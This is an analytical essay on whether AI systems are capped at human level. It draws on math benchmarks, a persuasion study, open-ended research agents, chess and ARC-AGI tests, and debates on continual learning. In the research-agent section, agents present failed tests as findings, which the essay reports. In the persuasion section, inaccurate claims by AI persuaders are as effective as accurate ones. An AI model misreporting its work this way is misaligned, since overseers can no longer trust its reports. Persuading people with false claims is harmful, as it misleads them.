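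It is hard to say which expert Astra beat, because the MIT competition used problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and its teams provide no baseline for Tier 4. Probably no single mathematician would solve all 43 problems, because they come from many branches of mathematics, but that concerns breadth rather than depth. On each problem, Astra matched a specialist who already had the answer. This rules out a cap below the expert on this kind of problem, but it doesn't show that a model can go deeper than the specialist. Problems that nobody has solved are still far harder for Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it solved 3% of their set.

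Proofs are harder to mark than final answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a group of mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI systems. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal does when it accepts a paper with minor revisions, and some proofs were so close to the line that the final scores were uncertain. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques for as long as necessary. One used a strategy that the problem's writers had thought of but found too tedious. This kind of persistence can let a model outdo an expert on a particular problem using only methods the expert already has.

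### Debaters and fundraisers

In persuasion, the audience decides who did better, so there is no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

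| Persuaders | Selection, pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | From the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, £24 an hour plus bonuses | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour plus bonuses, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
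| Coached elite debaters (43) | The same, with about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructed to persuade by providing information | about 13 |

The comparison is unusually favourable to the humans. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and in every group except the random laypeople, the four most persuasive people won prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, saw how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

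Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who might have rivalled the AI systems behind these averages. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI in the same analysis, which pulls extreme results towards the average to allow for luck. Without this correction, three estimates were significantly above the AI's by the usual statistical standard, but chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

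The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems can deliver. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims per conversation changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI systems' advantage is therefore not evidence that their arguments were sounder.

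The task was to change people's minds in a text conversation, and the AI systems did it better than the experts. A defender of the cap could still say that the systems only did what a good debater does, but faster, which is the exception the 2018 research plan allowed for imitators. Anyone who proposes a cap therefore has to state beforehand whether a win through speed counts.

The study's conditions also limit how far the result applies to other experts. Competitive debaters normally speak, but here they had to type each reply from scratch, without pasting in prepared text or starting to write while they waited. Their audience was strangers who had signed up for paid surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

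A further experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effects on opinion also faded. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

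### Researchers on their own questions

Exams and persuasion contests end with a score, but a researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work on agents, which are AI systems that can run programs and carry out long tasks by themselves. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not the papers themselves. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

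The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs, further money for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

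The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with a hypothesis. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though neither paper met its agent's own standard. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

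The experts beat the agents in this test. They had spent months on their questions while the agents had six days, but the agents' unspent budgets suggest time was not the main obstacle. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model.

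A defender of a cap at the expert can cite this study, but it doesn't show why the agents failed. They may have failed because their training imitated human text, or because it rewarded tasks with quick, checkable results, which are scarce in research. If the second explanation is right, agents should improve once developers find a way to reward research judgement. Newer models have appeared since these runs, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them.

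An AI reviewer's verdicts could provide such a reward if the reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human graders later raised, but they listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The reviewer that the agents consulted most, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. Both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from its verdicts whether it can recognise good work or simply rejects everything.

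## Separating stored knowledge from reasoning about new problems

The agents that fell short on the two research questions used a model trained on far more machine learning papers than their graders could ever read. Knowing a lot and working something out are different abilities, and psychologists distinguished them long before computers could do much of either.

Raymond Cattell proposed in the 1940s that intelligence tests measure two abilities, and he and his student John Horn developed the idea in the 1960s. Crystallized intelligence is the use of stored knowledge and practised skill, which a vocabulary test measures well. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about new kinds of problems, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar series. People who do well on one tend to do well on the other, partly because good reasoners learn more. But fluid scores usually decline from early adulthood,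 while vocabulary often keeps growing for decades.

A test that measures fluid reasoning in people may measure crystallized knowledge in a language model. Most people who attempt a shape puzzle have seen few like it, but a model may have trained on thousands of worked examples. The terms "fluid" and "crystallized" therefore need new definitions before anyone applies them to machines.

### Two definitions for machines

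One online essay about AI defines the terms by computation. Crystallized intelligence is what a system achieves with very little of it, such as a single pass through its network. Fluid intelligence is how much better the system does when it uses all the computation it has for thinking. If S is the score on a task,

crystallized = S(little computation)

fluid = S(full computation) − S(little computation)

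AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that suggests good moves without searching ahead. The program then searches through possible continuations and usually finds a better move. The network's first suggestion reflects crystallized intelligence, and the improvement from searching reflects fluid intelligence. Similarly, a person playing very fast chess relies mostly on stored patterns, while slower chess gives them more time to work out moves.

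Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, define the terms by familiarity instead. Crystallized intelligence is performance on problems like those in the training data, and fluid intelligence is performance on problems unlike them. They measure the difference as

gap = average error on unfamiliar problems − average error on familiar problems

A small gap indicates strong fluid intelligence, as long as the model beats chance on the familiar problems.

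The two definitions can classify the same work differently. A model might spend an hour trying every textbook technique on a textbook problem until one works. This is fluid intelligence by the computation definition, because the extra thinking produced the answer, but crystallized intelligence by the familiarity definition. Anyone who says language models lack fluid intelligence should therefore say which definition they mean.

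### The distinction at each reference level

Whichever definition we choose, the distinction between stored knowledge and new reasoning applies at every reference level. Each cell of this grid gives one thing a model would have to do to match or beat the humans in that row:

| | Stored knowledge | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Answer exam questions in a hundred subjects | Work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a first-time player |
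| Expert | Answer short chemistry questions better than people with doctorates in chemistry | Find a better move than a grandmaster in a position unlike any in recorded games |
| Collective | Know every fact that at least one person has written down | Prove a theorem that no mathematician has been able to prove |

A model can do well in one column and badly in the other. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA mainly provide evidence for the top two cells in the left column, though both also require some reasoning. A model that scores very well on them might still play a new game very badly.

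A model can know everything that people have written down, but storage alone can't take it beyond their pooled knowledge, because somebody already knew each fact. To surpass the collective, a model has to produce something new. Saying that language models "only recall" therefore implies a cap at pooled knowledge, which is far above what any individual knows.

### How to test for new reasoning

Two models can both average 80% on a test made up equally of familiar, unusual and entirely new problems, even if one scores 98%, 85% and 57% on the three types and the other scores 82%, 80% and 78%. The average doesn't show that the first model does much worse on new problems, so a test of fluid intelligence should report how performance changes as problems get further from the training data.

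Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate how far a test problem is from the problems the model has seen. They can count how often a problem appears in public databases, generate problems at random, or write new ones after the model has finished training. They also need to know whether the more distant problems are harder for people, because if people's scores fall just as steeply, the model's falling score doesn't mean that it was relying on memory.

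Another danger is leakage, which happens when test problems or close copies reach the training data. Keeping the problems private helps. A much higher score on published problems than on private ones is a warning sign, and so is reasoning that uses information missing from the prompt. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning about one ARC puzzle referred to green and magenta squares, although the prompt contained only numbers. The colours matched the ones ARC normally uses for those numbers, so ARC's format was evidently in the training data, though that puzzle may not have been.

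Testers can also change a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong. Language models used to answer altered riddles as if they were the originals, though newer ones often account for the change. A harder test would be a chess variant in which controlling the centre of the board is a mistake. People make such mistakes too, so this kind of test also needs a human baseline.

### Chess positions at increasing distance

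Pleiss and colleagues used chess because they could estimate how familiar a position is. Every game starts from the same position, but the number of possible continuations grows so fast that most games soon reach positions nobody has recorded. They tested this by comparing 50 simulated games with a database of 2.7 million games between masters. The database's coverage of positions was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left on the board.

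They then built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in the masters' database.
- Related positions came from playing random legal moves from the start of the game. None was in the database, but most still looked like the early part of a game.
- Random positions had ten pieces per side scattered over the board, subject to the rules about which positions are valid.

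The researchers gave each position as a line of text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for the best move. They ran GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning. They used the chess program Stockfish to measure, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), how much each move worsened the player's position. A move that loses less than 10 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. They counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

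Across the three sets, the average loss was 808 for GPT-3.5, 540 for GPT-4o and 464 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The share of legal moves rose from 25% to 58% to 66%. Illegal moves added so much to the loss that every model did worse than a program that chose legal moves at random, except GPT-5 on familiar positions. When the researchers counted only legal moves, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move on familiar positions, about a quarter of what random play lost. On random positions, none of the models did better than random play.

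Progress between generations also depended on how familiar the positions were. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the paper reports improvements of 70% on familiar positions, 11% on related ones and 6% on random ones. Several of its other percentages exaggerate the gain because they divide by the later, smaller error. For example, it reports the drop from 808 to 540 as a 49.5% reduction, when it is 33%. If the generational figures were calculated the same way, the real improvements were about 41%, 10% and 5%, which still shrink as familiarity falls.

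Reasoning helped on all three sets. The paper gives GPT-5's losses with moderate reasoning on familiar and random positions, and the rest of the losses in this table follow from its averages and percentages:

| Positions | Loss with minimal reasoning | Loss with moderate reasoning | Reduction | Tokens per move with moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | about 51 | 12 | 77% | 3,426 |
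| Related | about 466 | about 69 | 85% | 11,800 |
| Random | about 873 | 299 | 66% | 16,953 |

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve stored knowledge, because the improvement per token was 89% smaller on random positions than on familiar ones. But they measure improvement as a proportion of the remaining error, which favours the familiar positions, where little error remained. In absolute terms, a thousand tokens of reasoning reduced the error by about 12 centipawns on familiar positions and about 34 on each of the other sets. This measure favours the unfamiliar positions, where there was much more error to remove. The data therefore don't settle whether reasoning mainly helps with retrieval.

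They also describe the loss of 299 on random positions as a game-losing disadvantage on every move, but an average can't show how bad each move was. A model that played perfectly 70% of the time and illegally 30% of the time would average 300. It would have a serious problem with the rules, but its legal moves would be excellent.

How strong GPT-5's fluid intelligence was depends on the definition. It was weak under the familiarity definition, since the model played far worse on random positions than on familiar ones, but considerable under the computation definition, since thinking for longer removed two thirds of the error on random positions. Play collapsed to a random level only for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for the older models.

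No people took part, so the study doesn't place GPT-5 at any reference level. The researchers acknowledge that the random positions look absurd to experts and mostly test short-term calculation rather than strategy. Human players might also do much worse on them. *LLM CHESS* (2025) comes closer to a comparison with people because it rated some language models on their games against chess engines. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, was rated only 758. The small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on game records reached about 1500, although the ratings may not be exactly comparable.

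Pleiss and colleagues projected that progress on unfamiliar positions would nearly stop within two more generations of models. They called for caution because the projection rests on only two steps, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They also cited ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of weak reasoning because models solved fewer than 3% of its puzzles at the time, but that evidence is now out of date.

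### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC puzzles are the best-known attempt to test models on problems they haven't seen. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that the first two editions, which use static grids, measure "passive fluid intelligence" and that the third tests adapting on the fly.

Human testers averaged 75% on ARC-AGI-2, and their pooled score was 100%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, in line with the previous top scores. That is above the testers' average but below their pooled score. The test has no expert level because nobody is a specialist in puzzles they have never seen.

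Contestants have scored slightly higher with systems built for these puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% on its private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. These entries show what engineers can achieve on a known type of puzzle, not what a language model can do by itself.

The language models' scores show that they can infer a rule from a few examples, including rules that probably never appeared in that exact form in their training data. But by 2026 the format was no longer new to them. Developers had had years to produce similar puzzles and train models on them, so a high score may partly reflect practice. Practice improves people's scores too, but the people tested had far less of it.

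### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for. A system enters a simple game without instructions and has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that only actions that change the game count towards the score, so a system can think for any length of time without penalty. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026.

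The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | official | 0.37% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older material in long conversations. The run with the adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

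The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the 37-point gap comes from what it could remember during a game. OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. That is almost five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title reports a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

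Each score for Astra suits a different comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison between the models is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. For a comparison with people, the 99.9% seems fairer, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Chollet, who created ARC, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software written for the test.

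His distinction matters because a model with no general ability can still score well on a test with software written for that test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had worked out the first game in advance, and their solution didn't work on the second.

The human baseline is an individual, but sources differ on which one. In March, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but the median is an easier standard to beat than the second-best player. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the result effectively "human parity". Scores stop at 100%, with no bonus for using fewer actions than the baseline, so even a score of 99.9% can't show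 how far a model has surpassed people. The test includes no practised players or teams, so it gives no evidence about experts or the collective.

Astra's result is still strong evidence against the view that models only recall. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. But Astra may have been trained on similar games, since the format had been public for months. The score also comes from a finished system, so it doesn't show what prediction alone can do.

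A test by Guanghan Ning suggests how much preparation might matter. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, about level with two other leading models and only modestly above its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, but the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

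### Are language models mostly crystallized?

Some people accept that models reason to some extent but attribute most of their success to stored patterns. One essayist who holds this view once expected any system with human-level scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, to be generally intelligent. Models then did very well on the SAT but remained mediocre at many other things. The essayist now claims that a model has much weaker fluid intelligence than a person with the same skill on familiar tasks, but rejects the idea that models are parrots.

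If so, progress should follow the training data. Models should improve fastest in mathematics, programming and games, where developers can easily generate problems and check the answers automatically. They should improve more slowly in medicine, where an experiment may take months and involve many interacting causes. They should also do worse on long projects than their results on short tasks suggest, because fewer complete examples of long projects exist and the model has to select which of its learned methods apply. A model might therefore become an excellent programming assistant without ever developing the judgement of a senior researcher.

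Several results in the chess study and on Witness fit the prediction, as does the contrast between models' engineering skill and their poor research judgement in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. But uneven progress is weak evidence, because tasks with plenty of data also tend to have clear goals and quick feedback, which would help a system with strong fluid intelligence too. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a task with quick feedback but no similar examples in training. ARC-AGI-3 came close at its launch, and models scored below 1%. By September it was no longer a clean test, because developers had seen the format.

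The same essay gives reasons to doubt its own thesis. Models have become much better at chess since 2023, especially with the arrival of reasoning models, although the number of chess games in their training data probably hasn't changed much. Their answers also keep improving as they think for longer, which simple recall wouldn't explain. The writer gave only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence would seriously slow AI progress.

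One argument against sharply dividing stored knowledge from reasoning is that the two lie on a continuum. Shallow rules of thumb that work only in a narrow setting are at one end, and the ability to invent the concepts that any new situation requires is at the other. Most useful methods lie in between. For example, trying a smaller version of a problem first is a stored habit, but it helps with problems that nobody has seen. One reader added that a model trained on varied tasks might also store habits of exploration, such as what to try when the rules are unknown.

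People also combine stored knowledge with reasoning when they solve new problems. Mathematicians prove new theorems using concepts they learned from others, and would make much less progress if they had to rediscover calculus each time. A model's use of stored patterns is therefore not enough to establish a cap. Anyone arguing for one also has to explain why the model's patterns would run out at some point when people's don't.

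Stored knowledge can also grow through reasoning. AlphaGo started from human games, then played against itself and trained its network on the results, so that it could immediately suggest moves it had previously found only by searching. A language model could similarly solve problems slowly and then train on its solutions. Results are easier to check in Go, where the rules determine who won, than in most subjects people write about. But where a reliable check exists, the model's stored knowledge can grow beyond what humans have recorded.

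### Can imitation teach a system to keep learning?

That loop requires someone to retrain the network. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a model's weights in large steps before releasing it. A user telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change the weights, whereas a person's brain changes throughout life. Researchers call the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills continual learning.

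Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating a learner that has it. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, changing its own weights as it goes. Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the program's moves at every stage. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. The original program would keep improving if it continued to run, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not discover strategies far beyond any it had seen.

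Byrnes argues that a transformer with fixed weights cannot, in practice, imitate a learning program over the long run. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, and would eventually identify the learning program and run it. A real transformer can consider only what fixed weights can compute, so it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes in its temporary calculations. He concludes that the only realistic way to get the results of a large learning process is to run that process.

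Byrnes imagines a man called Joe who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe before and after that month, because there is writing by people who don't know the subject and by people who do. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning that changed Joe, at least well enough to spend years building a field that isn't in its training data.

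Byrnes also proposes an experiment that nobody has carried out. Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts build on each other, so a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of such steps before it has to produce the next token. He argues that writing notes would not help, because the model would also have to read the notes without having learned the subject.

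One commenter replied that a model can get around the limit by writing. It can work out one idea, write a clear explanation, and build the next idea on that explanation. The stored results of reading the explanation would do the same job as changed weights. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write notes it can easily understand, and to try another explanation when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own notes would be no different from extra textbook pages.

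This disagreement is about how much a model can understand from its prompt, which the linear algebra experiment could test. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant but not decisive. Astra learned the rules of new games without changing its weights, and did better when it kept more of its earlier reasoning. But the games are simple enough for an untrained person to solve, whereas linear algebra takes most people months to learn.

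Other commenters thought Byrnes was wrong to blame imitation learning. If the obstacle is a fixed number of layers and frozen weights, it would affect a transformer trained by any method, including reinforcement learning. A different kind of network might learn, through imitation, how to keep learning. One commenter reported a small experiment in which a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward at each step, imitated a simple learning method for 50 steps and then continued to learn up to step 100. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough internal state could do this in principle, but doesn't expect it to be practical on the scale that matters.

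Another commenter cited published experiments in which a transformer seemed to have learned how to learn by watching another program. Byrnes asked whether the transformer had ever scored higher than the best play it had watched. The commenter conceded that the graph didn't show it doing so, because the transformer had probably seen later and better games than the graph included. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, then using the friend's strategy to win on your second try. He said you would have learned how to win that fight, but not how to learn.

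Developers might also avoid the problem by updating the weights. A recent method from the company Sakana uses a second network to turn a document into a small change to a model's weights almost immediately. A simpler option is to train each new model on what the previous one worked out. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights, but he leaves that question out of his main argument. He argues that if such a method worked, the continual learning would come from the procedure that updates the weights, not from imitation.

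Frozen weights may be good enough for many purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models with frozen weights to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Large context windows, good retrieval and careful notes might do for models what changing weights does for people. The article also gives reasons for doubt, including that a model can only read so much at once and that the right information is hard to find. The commenter who defended notes added that models already know the main concepts of AI research, so they might automate much of it without learning a whole new field.

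The argument implies a cap that depends on time. Byrnes allows that future language models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute, because people can't learn much in a minute. He denies that a sealed group of models with frozen weights could match what the geniuses would do in 100 years, when they would develop entirely new sciences. In Ngo's terms, the models might pass a test with a small t and fail one with a large t, even if the number of people stayed the same. The argument also applies to individuals, since someone who spends 20 years becoming an expert does the kind of learning Byrnes means. It doesn't affect the models' advantage in breadth.

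Readers of Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) brought up Byrnes's argument in the comments. In the essay, Alexander responds to people who dismiss the risks of AI because they think general intelligence needs a new approach, arguing that one might arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted s years has a probability of s/(s + t) of lasting at least t more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that an equally important advance comes within three years is 1 − 9/(9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

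These numbers are rough, since the only information about AI that the rule uses is the age of the last breakthrough. Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on them. Leading developers have little reason to pursue a different approach while their current one keeps improving with scale, but they would have strong reason to if it stopped. A limit on frozen transformers could therefore be real but last only until developers replaced them.

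## Testing a cap at the collective: results that no human had reached

If training on human text capped a model at the level of humanity as a whole, the model could still know more than any person and outperform every specialist, but it could never reach a result that no human had reached. The easiest way to reach such a result is to combine facts that different people know separately.

### Combining what two people know

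Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. No expert knows the answer to the question, but two experts each know one of the two facts needed to work it out. For example, one knows which town a singer was born in, another knows which country the town is in, and the question asks for the singer's country of birth. In skill selection, by contrast, at least one expert knows the answer.

The researchers reused their world of fictional facts, with a larger model of 1 billion weights because the task is harder. Each simulated expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The model trained on six million paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 two-step facts that each combined two facts from the same expert's cluster, so that it could learn what two-step questions look like. Every test question combined facts from two experts' clusters, and none appeared in the training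 text.

The model completed single facts almost perfectly but got only 34% of the crossing questions right. Shortcuts, such as always naming the most common country, would score about 20%. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised the score to 37%, but varying the phrasing of the two-step facts made no difference. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it scored over 60%.

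Abreu and colleagues argue that a network will combine facts if combining is simpler than memorising. A world of 1,000 entities with 20 relations each would contain 20,000 single facts but 400,000 two-step questions (1,000 × 20 × 20). A network that stores the single facts and one rule for chaining them needs far less capacity than one that stores every two-step answer. This saving grows with the number of two-step examples the network has to fit, and the model's accuracy did rise steadily with that number.

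None of the experts could answer any of the test questions alone, so the model outdid every individual. Strictly, it also exceeded their pooled knowledge, because even the best person on each question didn't know the answer. But two experts would have got every question right after talking for a minute. The experiment is therefore evidence against a cap at pooled knowledge, but not against a cap at organised work, even if that work is only a conversation between two people.

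To exceed the collective, a model needs skill discovery, which means reaching a result that nobody could get by combining what the sources know. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover this. Skill discovery is hard to define. In mathematics, for example, every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so in a sense every proof only combines known things. We call a proof a discovery because nobody had found that combination before, often despite years of trying. To judge a claimed discovery, we therefore need to know whether anyone already had the result, how much of the work people did, and who checked it.

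### Models as libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case for a collective cap. It compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. People perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, and cultural technologies pass the results on. On this view, a model can't make discoveries, just as a library can't, however many books it holds.

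They also give a statistical reason. Developers train models to reproduce the probabilities of text on average, so models should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They describe the weakness as a trade-off, in which a statistical model's good performance in common cases comes with worse performance in rare ones. They add that a model may give no sign that it is in an unfamiliar situation.

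Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in forms others can use. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people who could never have invented it learn it. Shalizi thinks models provide stored intellect rather than creative intelligence.

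The comparison with markets weakens the case for a cap. A market price summarizes the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom could have worked it out alone. Farrell and colleagues say that such summaries go beyond what individuals know, and they expect that models could help find patterns "invisible to any particular human". Shalizi notes in a footnote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond any individual mind, and says he has no idea what the equivalent achievements of large models might be.

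The statistical argument also depends on judging a model by its typical answer. But a model that rarely finds a correct proof will probably still find one if it makes enough attempts. Where a computer can check each attempt, a model that is usually wrong on new problems can still make discoveries, though this takes a lot of computation.

### Why had the models discovered nothing?

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure.

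Nobody has met such a person, so we can't be sure what they would notice. People do miss connections between published findings for years. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that some medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while others reported that fish oil had roughly the opposite effects. Neither group of researchers had made the connection.

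One reason is the number of possible connections. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and considering each pair for one second would take nearly 16,000 years. Storing two facts also doesn't guarantee connecting them. In the two-hop experiment, the model could state almost all the single facts but rarely joined them unless it wrote out the middle step.

Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, attributes the problem to two missing faculties. Models are frozen, so they can't learn from their own thoughts, and they do nothing between prompts, whereas people's minds wander and occasionally hit on something. Gwern proposes a program that would do this deliberately:

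1. It picks two concepts at random from a large store.
2. A model looks for an unobvious link between them.
3. A second model rates the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where they can form new pairs.

Nearly all the pairs would produce nothing useful. Gwern guesses that this background search might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use of a model, a price few customers would pay for a rare insight. The proposal also depends on the second model's judgement, and outside mathematics and programming there may be no reliable way to tell a brilliant idea from one that only sounds brilliant.

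The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, gave a shorter answer in 2023: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He later became less sure, but some of the evidence from 2026 supports it. In March, two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a research problem that no mathematician had solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, could then solve it at least some of the time. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had proved the existence of non-sofic groups, a kind of algebraic object that mathematicians had long sought. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that two models already available to the public then proved this too, in an ordinary chat window. Knowing that a problem has a solution makes it easier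 to solve, so this doesn't prove that the older models could have done it first.

These examples answer only part of Patel's question. In each one, a person chose the problem and asked a model to solve it, but Patel wondered why models don't notice things that nobody has asked about. That kind of discovery would need something like Gwern's program, or a person who happens to ask the right question.

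### A fixed list of open problems

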